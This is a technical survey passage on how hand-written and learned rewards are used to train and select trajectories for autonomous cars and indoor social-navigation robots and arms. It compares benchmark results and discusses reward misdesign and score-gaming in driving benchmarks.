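Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* the gap it should keep, a the acceleration limit and δ a setting. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, and the car drives at 10 m/s with a target of 15. If the gap is 20 metres and should be at least 12, the car accelerates at 0.44 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, it brakes at 0.64 m/s².

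At every step, PDM-Closed does the following:

1. Find the lanes along the route on the map and take their centreline.
2. Predict that all other road users keep their current speed and direction.
3. Apply the car-following rule with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on the centreline and one metre to either side of it. This gives 15 trajectories.
4. Simulate each trajectory for four seconds, including the errors the car's controller would make in following it.
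5. Score the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the best. If even that one would crash within two seconds, brake hard.

| Score on 1,118 scenarios | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed loop | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Intelligent Driver Model alone | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
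| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |

An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned network to PDM-Closed, beat 24 other teams. The competition averaged the open-loop and closed-loop scores, and PDM-Closed is bad at predicting human drivers. The network changed only the part of each plan beyond two seconds, which the simulator's controller ignores, so the car drove exactly as it did with PDM-Closed alone. When Dauner and colleagues let the network change the whole plan, the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

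The result showed that a search over only 15 candidates can be much safer than a network that imitates people. It provides little evidence about policies trained on a reward, because the learned planners in the table were trained by imitation. PDM-Closed also benefited from a score that closely resembled the benchmark's own and a simulator that gave it a perfect map and everyone's exact position. It cannot change lanes, and its developers tested it in only one simulator.

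### A trained policy that still compares candidates

In *CarPlanner*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy that outperformed PDM-Closed in one of the two closed-loop tests. The policy builds a trajectory for each combination of up to five routes and 12 average speeds, giving up to 60 candidates. It keeps the route and average speed fixed while building each trajectory, which stops it from switching between plans partway through.

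CarPlanner belongs to both approaches. Its training reward is hand-written. At each step, the policy loses points for its distance from where the human driver was, and another point if it hits something or leaves the road. At run time, a selector chooses among the candidates by combining hand-written scores for safety, progress and comfort with a network's estimate of which route and speed a human would choose.

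| Closed-loop score on 261 scenarios | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.05 | 91.64 |
| PLUTO, trained by imitation | 91.92 | 90.03 |
| CarPlanner | 94.07 | 91.10 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute CarPlanner's weaker result in reactive scenarios to training in which the other vehicles never responded to the car. On a different set of 318 non-reactive scenarios, CarPlanner led PDM-Closed by only 0.24 points. It made more progress but had a slightly worse collision score.

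CarPlanner also reports results for a version trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. With the best settings for each, imitation scored 93.41 and reinforcement learning 94.07. Most of CarPlanner's lead over PDM-Closed therefore seems to come from the candidates and the selector, which both versions share.

The same comparison includes one planner with a learned reward, Gen-Drive. It generates trajectories with a network trained first by imitation and then with a reward model fitted to an AI model's preferences. The second stage raised its score on the 318 scenarios from 85.1 to 87.5, with fewer collisions and more progress. PDM-Closed scored higher, at 91.2.

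### Practising crashes in reconstructed streets

PDM-Closed and CarPlanner both receive exact positions from the simulator. A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that also renders what the cameras would see when the car leaves the recorded path. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as many small translucent blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. They reconstructed 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic, trained on 3,968 of them and kept the other 337 for a closed-loop test.

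The policy first learned to imitate 2,000 hours of expert driving. It then alternated between PPO in the reconstructions and more imitation, taking four PPO steps for each imitation step. The reward consists only of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human's path or turning too far from the human's heading. Any of these also ends the attempt. The finished policy chooses a speed and a steering movement every half second without scoring alternatives.

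| Last stage of training | Collisions in the 337 test scenes |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 |
| PPO only | 48 |
| PPO and imitation, 4:1 | 30 |
| PPO and imitation, 8:1 | 42 |

These counts follow from the published collision ratios. The best of three other imitation-trained systems, VADv2, had 91 collisions. The benefit depended heavily on extra training terms that guide the policy toward actions that avoid each penalty, such as braking to avoid a collision ahead or steering right if the obstacle is on the left. Without these terms, the policy had 84 collisions, more than with imitation alone.

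All the test scenes came from the same collection of recordings as the training scenes and were reconstructed with the same method. The imitation-trained policies had never trained on rendered images, so part of RAD's advantage may come from its familiarity with such images. The other road users also followed their recorded movements, so a driver behind the car never braked for it.

### Training on scores alone

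Practising in a simulator that renders images is expensive. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, avoided it by treating each recorded scene as a single decision among 16,384 fixed trajectories. A program calculates the rule-based EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score, for every trajectory in every scene, and the policy learns to give high-scoring ones more probability:

change in the weights ∝ average over scenes of Σ A(s, a) · ∇π(a | s)

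The sum is over all the trajectories on the list, and A is the score minus a penalty for contradicting the previous plan, then rescaled. Ordinary policy-gradient training uses only the one action the policy tried. When Li and colleagues trained that way, their model scored 75.0 on ordinary test scenes instead of 85.3.

The policy is trained with a rule-based reward and never learns to copy what the human driver did in a scene, although the fixed trajectories come from recorded driving. At run time, the car chooses the trajectory with the best combination of the policy's probability and several scores predicted by a learned scorer.

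On ordinary scenes, the same network scored slightly higher, at 86.2, when it imitated human driving. On NAVSIM's harder scenes, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for GTRS-Dense, an imitation-based scorer with the same image network. PDM-Closed, which was given exact positions, scored 51.3. But in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, ZTRS led GTRS-Dense by only 0.3 points, 28.9 to 28.6. It did better than GTRS-Dense in the easy and hard scenes and worse in the medium and extreme ones.

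### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

Rule-based rewards are easier to read than learned ones, but they can still be wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for them. Four reveal definite problems:

- The reward pays for a way of driving, such as staying in one lane, rather than for good outcomes.
- It ranks two drives in the opposite order from people.
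- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It has a loophole, such as points for driving in circles.

The other four are warning signs: missing factors, factors that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

Knox and colleagues checked whether published rewards rank a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards they could test this way, seven gave the crash a higher score.

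Suppose a reward gives one point per metre and subtracts 100 points for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, and a parked car scores zero. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points corrects the ranking, since the car that crashes now scores −9,500. But a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres earns 10,000 points between crashes, so it scores the same as the parked car, and any car that crashes less often scores higher. If the designers would accept a crash only once in 100,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be 100 million points.

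Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

PDMS, the original NAVSIM score, correctly ranks standing still above crashing into another road user, because such a crash makes the whole score zero. A car that stands still when it could safely move gets full marks for comfort and time-to-collision, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. But a perfect trajectory scores 1, so a plan with a 42% chance of crashing and a 58% chance of a perfect result has the same average score as standing still. Raising the predicted collision mark to the tenth power, as DrivoR's developers did, would lower this break-even risk to about 5%.

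CarPlanner had the opposite problem. Without the term for distance from the human driver's path, its reward only penalized crashing and leaving the road, and a car can avoid both by staying parked. The policy learned to stay nearly still, and its closed-loop score fell from 94 to 32. The distance term fixed this, but it would fail the first of the eight checks because it rewards a way of driving rather than an outcome.

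### A learned reward, used both ways

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rules with a vision-language model of about one billion parameters. The model receives the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command and a proposed trajectory. It writes out its reasoning and then gives seven scores. Five are the parts of PDMS, one is for following the navigation command, and one is for obeying red lights and solid lines.

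For this reward, a simulator calculated the parts of PDMS, a simple rule checked the command, and a larger AI model judged legality, with no human ratings. On 5,000 test samples, DriveReward was right about collisions in 81% of cases, about leaving the road in 81%, and about the command and legality in at least 97%.

Chen and colleagues then trained a driving policy with several versions of the reward and tested it in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. DriveReward had learned only from real recordings, with no data from the simulator.

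| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| RL on the PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| RL on rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| RL on rule-based PDMS and the learned command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward produced about three quarters of the gain produced by the rule it imitates. It was most useful where it added something the rule leaves out. With every reward, the car failed most routes and comfort dropped sharply. The drop is hard to interpret because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether Bench2Drive's comfort limits, which come from earlier benchmarks, still measure comfort in a closed-loop simulator.

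The same reward helped much less in selecting trajectories at run time than in training, where it raised the PDMS of three policies by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Using it to choose among four trajectories from AdaThinkDrive, another driving policy, raised the PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5. A perfect selector would have reached 93.0. The progress score rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the scores for collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision all fell slightly.

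One likely reason is that AdaThinkDrive rarely crashes. If DriveReward misjudges one trajectory in five, most of its collision warnings for such a policy are false alarms. A selector acts on each of these mistakes, while training averages over many scenes, so random errors partly cancel out. The two uses involved different policies, so their results are not directly comparable.

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards both in training and in choosing the final plan. It trains one network by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on rule-based scores. The second network proposes changes to the first one's trajectory, and a learned reward model picks the final plan. This method achieved a PDMS of 91.2. Applying the second network's changes to recorded human trajectories instead raised their score from 94.7 to 95.5. Both results are from NAVSIM and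 are not closed-loop.

### More points without better driving

A policy trained on a benchmark's score can improve the score without driving better. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens on the NAVSIM benchmark. For example, NAVSIM's score, PDMS, gives no weight to driving in the right direction. When they shifted 42 trajectories sideways so that the car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, while progress and safety stayed nearly the same, the average PDMS changed by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

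NAVSIM scores comfort only as pass or fail, and just 0.14% of the evaluations failed the comfort check. Among trajectories that pass, a smooth one scores no higher for comfort than a shaky one. The benchmark scores the motion of a simulated controller following the plan, rather than the plan itself, and the controller smooths out much of the shaking.

Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after optimisation. Heading jitter in the table is the sum of the changes in how sharply a plan turns, so a plan that keeps swerving has a high value.

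| Before → after reinforcement learning | PDMS | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive (version 1 → 2) | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it still had real driving mistakes to correct, and it could choose only from a fixed list of human-like trajectories. Qwen-Drive's reward also included closeness to the human driver's trajectory, which may be why its plans became only slightly shakier.

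The same gap appeared with search at run time. When Zhu and colleagues chose the highest-scoring trajectory from TOAD's search, the PDMS rose but the car kept to the driving direction less often. TOAD's safeguards reduced this effect later in the search.

Shaky plans do little harm as long as a controller smooths them. But in closed-loop tests, Zhu and colleagues found that optimisation could go from improving results to worsening them when they changed how the simulator carried out the plans. A policy trained on the score can therefore depend on the controller used in scoring.

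### Do benchmark gains carry over to closed-loop driving?

NAVSIM's first version lets the car plan only once per scene, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies it as open-loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether its scores still predict closed-loop results, using published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. They found no significant correlation among seven methods for the older measure, distance from the human's trajectory.

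NAVSIM and Bench2Drive mostly agree on which methods are weak and which are strong, but their rankings of the best methods agree less reliably. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM with 91.6 and had the best safety scores of all the methods. On Bench2Drive it came fifth with 66.8, while SparseDriveV2, which had a NAVSIM score (PDMS) of 92.0, reached 89.2. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. The NAVSIM progress score predicted the closed-loop score better than the collision-avoidance score did, probably because nearly all the methods already scored high on avoiding collisions.

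Reinforcement learning has also improved closed-loop scores directly, as in RAD and DriveReward. Zhu and colleagues report that it raised the nuPlan score of a policy called Plan-R1 by 3.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 points in reactive traffic. The policy's plans became steadier, but the car's sharpest changes in acceleration got worse.

The clearest example of benchmark results not carrying over to closed-loop driving comes from ordinary turns at junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. The four released models with a score on NAVSIM's second version had successfully planned 86% to 95% of the turns in that benchmark. In closed loop, they completed between 9% and 68% of turns, even though the rules were more lenient.

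| Turns completed | PDMS | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | no score | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| openpilot, retrained by Gao and colleagues | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

DrivoR has the highest PDMS of the models but completed few turns in AlpaSim. The models usually did best in the simulator their developers had worked with. For example, *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that the garage model is a version of TransFuser that the organisers of a driving challenge trained further in AlpaSim.

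The closest to a direct comparison between the two uses of a reward is between DrivoR and AutoVLA. DrivoR uses a learned scorer to choose among trajectories at run time, while AutoVLA is a policy trained by reinforcement learning on rule-based scores. DrivoR completed more turns than AutoVLA in two of the three simulators. But their networks and inputs also differ, and AutoVLA had trouble even on straight roads in Odyssey, so the difference can't be attributed to run-time selection.

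Most failed turns involved no other vehicle. The car left the road, hit a roadside object, stalled or missed the turn. Small heading errors were often enough to cause a failure. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° towards the model's weaker side at the start of a turn it normally completed, it failed between a fifth and a third of the time. When they corrected each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, the car completed about half of the previously failed turns they tested. NAVSIM can't reveal this weakness, because each plan starts on or near the human driver's path.

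The most effective remedy was to retrain a driving model without a reward. Gao and colleagues started with the model from openpilot, an open-source system for keeping a car in its lane. They retrained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded driving and then with DAgger, in which the policy drives and a teacher labels the correct path from the positions it reaches. In the AlpaSim simulator, the share of turns the model completed rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. The share also rose in the two simulators it had not trained in, from 11% to 56% in one and from 3% to 47% in the other.

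Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. HUGSIM inserts extra vehicles into most of its scenes, and in a quarter of all scenes one of them steers towards the car. A replay of the human's drive, which cannot react to these vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. The overall score therefore mostly measures how a planner reacts to scripted traffic. ZTRS's tiny lead over GTRS-Dense in HUGSIM is almost no evidence of how well either planner turns.

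### What companies have published

Several of these systems come from company research groups, and their papers describe the rewards in some detail.

| Company involved | System | Reward in training | Choice at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional | TreeIRL | Scorer learned from human driving | Tree search with hand-written rewards, then the learned scorer |
| Horizon Robotics | RAD | Hand-written penalties, plus imitation | The policy acts directly |
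| Cainiao, part of Alibaba | CarPlanner | Hand-written, including distance from the human | Hand-written scores and a learned estimate of human choices |
| NVIDIA | ZTRS | Rule-based EPDMS | Policy probabilities and learned predictions of the scores |
| Xiaomi | DriveReward | Learned from a simulator and an AI model, with or without rules | The learned reward, in a separate experiment |

NVIDIA also developed Alpamayo. In their study of turns, Gao and colleagues list an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, among the models that developers fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on trajectory scores. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo's researchers found that when a network of one type gets more data and computing power, its closed-loop failures fall predictably as its open-loop error falls. The relationship does not hold between different types of network. The finding helps a company predict how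 its own model will improve, but it doesn't show which reward the cars use.

These papers describe research systems, so they are weak evidence about the software in cars that customers ride in or buy. Only Motional's system has results from public roads, and no trained policy drove the same routes.

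## How are learned rewards used in indoor robots that work near people?

People in an office corridor expect a robot to be polite as well as safe, but the corridor has none of the lanes, speed limits and traffic lights that a car's planner can rely on. Researchers have tried learned rewards for this problem in wheelchairs, wheeled robots and four-legged robots. For robot arms, they mostly use learned scores to choose between motions that a general policy proposes.

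### Why politeness is hard to write as a rule

Suppose a robot 60 cm wide meets a person 50 cm wide in a corridor 2 metres wide. That leaves 90 cm to divide between the gap separating them and the gaps to the walls. If the robot had to keep a metre away from people, it would stop every time it met someone there. A minimum distance of 20 cm would let it through, but would also let it pass that close to someone in an otherwise empty lobby.

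In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) measured this trade-off with an ordinary path planner. When the required clearance was 80 cm, 60% of its paths were blocked. Reducing the clearance to 20 cm lowered that rate to 1%, but the minimum distance to people fell to 16 cm. A planner that used their learned model of human behaviour had no blocked paths and a minimum distance of 34 cm, and it moved faster than the ordinary planner did at either setting.

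Distance from people also doesn't determine which way the robot should go. If someone crosses the robot's path from right to left, a considerate driver steers towards where that person is now, because the person will have moved on by the time the robot gets there. A robot can also keep its distance from everyone and still be rude, for example by cutting a queue or driving between two people who are talking.

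Adding a distance penalty to a policy's reward can make the policy worse at avoiding people. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulator that they built from 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos. Their hand-written reward gave points for progress and for reaching the goal, and subtracted 5 for a collision. In one experiment, they added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of anyone. The resulting policy spent 0.42 seconds per episode within that distance instead of 0.19, and it hit pedestrians in 11.5% of episodes instead of 4.4%.

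### A learned cost in a path planner

Many path planners divide the floor into cells and search for the cheapest route through them. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) shows how a social cost fits into this search. The planner keeps extending the route through the cell s with the lowest value of

f(s) = gₙ(s) + hₙ(s) + w · (gₛ(s) + hₛ(s))

Here gₙ is the distance travelled so far and hₙ is an estimate of the distance remaining. Similarly, gₛ is the social cost so far and hₛ is an estimate of the social cost remaining, while w is the weight given to social cost. Suppose the direct route is 10 metres long but passes between two people talking, at a social cost of 4, while a detour of 13 metres disturbs nobody. With w = 0.5, the direct route has a total cost of 12, so the planner takes it. Raising w to 1 increases that total to 14, so the planner takes the detour.

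That paper assumes the social cost is already known. Kim and Pineau (2016), in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a social cost from an expert who drove a robotic wheelchair among people. They had only 17 recordings of one to three minutes each, mostly from an open-plan lab. They used a depth camera to estimate how crowded each cell was and how fast and in which direction people there were moving. The learned cost is a weighted sum of these features and the distance to the goal. The planner used this cost only when people were nearby, and otherwise took the shortest path.

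They compared this planner with the human driver and the dynamic window approach (DWA), a standard planner that scores the speeds and turning rates the robot could choose next. All three did each test ten times. The distances in the table run from the centre of the wheelchair to the centre of the person.

| | Human driver | DWA | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing: closest distance | 1.49 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
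| Person crossing: time to goal | 11.6 s | 13.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Busy hallway: closest distance | 0.97 m | 0.73 m | 1.06 m |
| Busy hallway: time to goal | 41.3 s | 45.3 s | 49.4 s |
| Busy hallway: commands given by a human | 100% | 68% | 18% |

When a person crossed, DWA steered to avoid their current position, got in their way and had to stop repeatedly. The learned cost gave more weight to where people were heading, so the wheelchair passed behind them. The hallway was new to the learned planner, and most of the interventions happened because its camera could not see people behind or beside it. DWA's hallway time looks good mainly because a human drove for two thirds of it.

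Kretzschmar and colleagues dealt with people who block the robot's way but will probably move over. If two people walk towards the robot side by side, they fill the hallway, and a planner that treats them as obstacles finds no way through. The learned model therefore gives a probability to the combined trajectories of everyone in the encounter, including the robot. It first assigns probabilities to who passes whom on which side, and then to the exact paths. The researchers set its weights with maximum entropy learning, in one case from an hour of recordings of four people walking around a room.

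The robot finds the most likely combined motion, follows its own part and replans five times a second. In one trial, a pedestrian insisted on the side the robot had chosen, and the robot switched to the other. The method assumes that people cooperate, an assumption that Kretzschmar and colleagues say would fail in an evacuation, for example.

They also showed animated trajectories to ten people and asked whether each came from a human or a program. The participants judged 68% of the model's trajectories to be human, compared with 79% of the real human trajectories and 35% of those from a well-known hand-written model in which pedestrians repel one another.

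### Planner, policy or both

Seneviratne and colleagues made the most direct comparison by using the learned reward HALO both in a planner and in training. They tested each version on a real wheeled robot, with ten trials in each place.

| Successful trials out of 10 | Outdoors, crosswalk | Outdoors, low light | Indoors, glass hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA with the HALO reward | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Policy trained on the HALO reward (IQL) | 8 | 9 | 8 |
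| Policy trained on the HALO reward (TD3-BC) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Policy trained on a hand-written reward (IQL) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DWA with laser scanner, no learned reward | 8 | 10 | 0 |

IQL and TD3-BC are two methods for training a policy on recorded data. With IQL, the learned reward worked much better than the hand-written one, and the policy succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for the planner, DWA. TD3-BC succeeded in only 9 with the same reward, so the choice of training method mattered more than the choice between planner and policy. IQL may have outperformed DWA because it estimates an action's long-term reward, whereas DWA plans only a short way ahead.

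Success rates also don't measure how considerately a robot moves around people. In low light, the planner stayed well away from pedestrians, while the trained policies took more direct routes and often passed closer to them. Ordinary DWA never got through the glass hallway because the laser scanner could not detect the walls.

Wang and colleagues compared their policy with an MPPI planner on a real four-legged robot. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or coming within 30 cm of a person. Indoors, the policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the planner in 5. Outdoors, the policy succeeded in 10 and the planner in 3. However, the policy received everyone's speed and direction, while the planner treated people as stationary obstacles and often held its course until someone was close. A planner that predicted people's movements might have done much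 better.

*A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (Debnath, Stein and Košecká, 2025) tests a planner, a policy and a combination of the two in one simulator with maps of home interiors. In the combination, a planner draws a route through the building as a series of waypoints, and a policy trained with a hand-written reward steers the robot along it and around people. If someone appears within 50 cm of the route, the planner draws a new one.

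| Success rate in six unfamiliar homes | People who avoid the robot | People who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| DWA | 82% | 49% |
| Policy on a fixed route | 86% | 55% |
| Policy, with replanning around people's current positions | 94% | 64% |
| Policy, with replanning around where people are heading | 92% | 66% |

Replanning the route helped a lot, but predicting where people were heading made little difference to success. The comparison between DWA and the policy alone is less certain because DWA's two success rates average 65%, but the study reports DWA's overall rate as 70%, the same as the policy's.

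*Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) describes a robot that normally follows an ordinary planner but, in difficult encounters, switches to a policy trained to imitate human driving. Study participants generally preferred it to a robot that used only the planner or only the policy.

### Measuring comfort

According to *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), navigation researchers mostly use minimum distance as a substitute for discomfort and rarely survey people about how they felt.

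Distance is a weak substitute for people's own reports of comfort. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had volunteers meet a robot one at a time and report how comfortable they felt. Most measures of the motion correlated only moderately with reported comfort. The best predictor combined all of them and had an odds ratio of 3.67. If it misjudged comfortable and uncomfortable encounters at the same rate, it would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward built from the same measurements would misjudge many encounters.

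People also care whether they can tell what the robot is about to do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), 45 people from a university passed a robot in a hallway as it used five strategies. Several were meant to make its intention easy to read. Participants rated one of these as less competent than the others, and complained that it "ignored my location" and seemed about to bump into them each time. A robot apparently needs to adapt to the person as well as signal its intention.

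Other studies use less direct tests. *RLSLM* (2025) trains a policy with a hand-written model of how people keep their distance. In virtual reality, users rated its paths as more comfortable than those of two other methods, and it avoided unnecessarily wide detours. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026), 80 people watched overhead videos of a robot and guessed how competent it seemed to the person following it. Ratings like these are easy to collect, but no physical robot approached the raters.

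### Robot arms: choosing between proposed actions

A mobile robot's planner can generate its own candidate paths. For an arm that has to pick up a cup, most random motions are useless, so the candidates usually come from a general vision-language-action policy. RoboMonkey, the system by Kwok and colleagues, works like this:

1. The policy proposes a few actions. Each consists of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper.
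2. The proposals vote on whether to open or close the gripper.
3. A program fits a bell curve to the other six numbers and draws new candidates from it, typically 16.
4. The verifier scores each candidate, given the camera image and the instruction.
5. The arm executes the best one, and the process starts again.

The verifier is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Nobody labelled its training data by hand. For each recorded moment, a program compared two of the policy's proposals and preferred the one closer to what the human expert did. Training minimises

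loss = −log σ(R_W − R_L − α · (Δ* − Δ)²)

R_W and R_L are the scores of the better and the worse action, and σ turns a number into a probability. Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which would keep pushing the two scores apart because the program's labels always agree. The last term compares the gap between the scores, Δ, with the actual difference in error, Δ*. If one proposal missed the expert's action by 0.1 and the other by 0.4, the scores should differ by about 0.3. The verifier can therefore distinguish a slightly worse action from a bad one.

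On the real arm, the gain described earlier was 24 successes instead of 14 in 40 trials. With so few trials, the true gain could be roughly 4 to 46 percentage points. The policy alone never put a banana in a yellow basket, because it could not tell the two yellow objects apart. On ten long simulated tasks, a verifier trained for those tasks raised average success from 49.8% to 56.5%. It added 23 points on the task of putting soup and sauce in a basket, but nothing on two tasks with a stove. More training data helped, although other verifiers described earlier made results worse with the same number of candidates.

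The main cost is time. Proposing and scoring 16 candidates takes about 650 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, so the arm makes only 1.5 decisions per second. Li, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *ELASTIC*, reduced such delays by training a small second policy to decide how much computation each moment needs. When an arm could reach for either of two mugs, it helps to compare several candidates. Just before contact, it helps more to refine one candidate precisely. The second policy's reward is

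verifier's score − α · (refinement steps) − β · (average number of candidates − 1)

On a real arm, this matched the success rate of choosing the best of ten candidates, with 34% less delay.

### Planning a sequence of skills

Longer tasks need another kind of search. Suppose a box is out of reach and the arm can use a hook to pull it closer. The easiest place to grasp the hook may be the middle, but then the hook won't reach the box. A robot that plans one skill at a time will choose the wrong grasp.

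Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats this as maximising the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. Each skill comes with a learned estimate, Q, of its chance of success in a given state, and a learned model predicts the state that the skill leaves behind. The planner multiplies the estimates:

chance of success ≈ Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ

Agia found that multiplying the success rates of the steps in a sequence approximates the success rate of the full task. If a robot grasps a hook in the middle, the grasp might work 99% of the time but the pull that follows only 30% of the time, so the sequence has about a 30% chance of success. Grasping the end might work 90% of the time and let the pull succeed 90% of the time, which gives 81%.

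The drawback is that overestimates multiply too. If five skills each succeed 80% of the time but the estimates are 90%, the planner predicts a 59% chance that all five succeed, when the actual chance is 33%. Agia's planner for spoken or written instructions, which uses a language model to help propose the sequence of skills, therefore also checks for situations outside the training data.

### Training the arm instead

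Engineers can avoid run-time scoring by training the policy with a general visual reward model beforehand. After this training, the drawer-opening arm described earlier succeeded more often but opened the wrong drawer far more often. RoboMonkey's gain was larger, but the tasks and starting policies differed. Its success rates also don't separate harmless failures, such as missing the cup, from harmful ones, such as moving the wrong object. A fair comparison would start with the same policy, use the same reward for selection and for training, and count the two kinds of failure separately.

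### Slow robots, varied homes and small computers

Indoor robots can take longer to decide than cars because they move more slowly. In the 650 milliseconds that RoboMonkey takes to decide, a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 33 cm, while a car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres. An arm can often pause while its planner searches, but people keep moving, and someone walking towards it at a normal 1.4 metres per second gets 90 cm closer in that time. Moving slowly can also be a problem. The only failure of Wang and colleagues' policy on the real robot came indoors, where a speed limit of half a metre per second left it too little time to get out of an approaching person's way.

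When the scorer is large, a trained policy takes less computing power to run than a planner. RoboMonkey uses 28 gigabytes of memory on a processor that costs more than most household robots. Wang and colleagues' navigation policy has 1.6 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than RoboMonkey's verifier. A planner with a simple learned cost function also needs little computing power, and Kim and Pineau's ran on the wheelchair's laptop.

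Homes vary in ways that training may not cover. When Wang and colleagues trained on a quarter of their videos, the policy hit pedestrians in 13.5% of test episodes, compared with 4.4% when they trained on all the videos. Seneviratne and colleagues report that their robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. It also misjudged its width, because the training data came from robots of different sizes. Both faults matter most in tight turns, which are common in a furnished flat.

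*OSCAR* (2026) describes a robot that learns, after it arrives in a building, how long to wait for an obstacle to clear before taking another route. In a test amid ordinary activity, the robot usually waited for people and more often drove around chairs. Its travel times varied a lot at first and settled after several trips.

### Whose preferences, and what happens when they change?

People disagree about good behaviour even in the same scene. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) showed 54 people images with three or four possible paths and asked which they would take. Their choices often split between several paths. The two paths that a vision-language model ranked highest matched the most popular human choices in most scenes, but a robot that follows the majority will still annoy some households.

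A robot's user and the pedestrians it passes can also want different things from the same trip. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) adjusts an ordinary planner's settings to each scene by imitating an expert's choices. In a blind test with ten groups, users and pedestrians both rated one version of the method safest, but they disagreed about the route, probably because the experts had tuned the settings mainly for the user.

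A household won't provide thousands of labels. Twenty comparisons can distinguish at most 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rewards, which is enough to set a few weights roughly but far too little to train a network that scores camera images. *CRED* (2026) therefore chooses informative pairs of trajectories for people to compare and fits a reward with a handful of weights. In its navigation task, each metre carries a penalty of 1 point, plus 0.1 on paving or 2 on grass. The penalty is 11 points for ten metres on paving and 21 for a seven-metre shortcut over grass, so a planner would stay on the paving. If the owner stops minding about the grass and its weight drops to 0.5, the shortcut's penalty falls to 10.5 and the planner takes it without any training.

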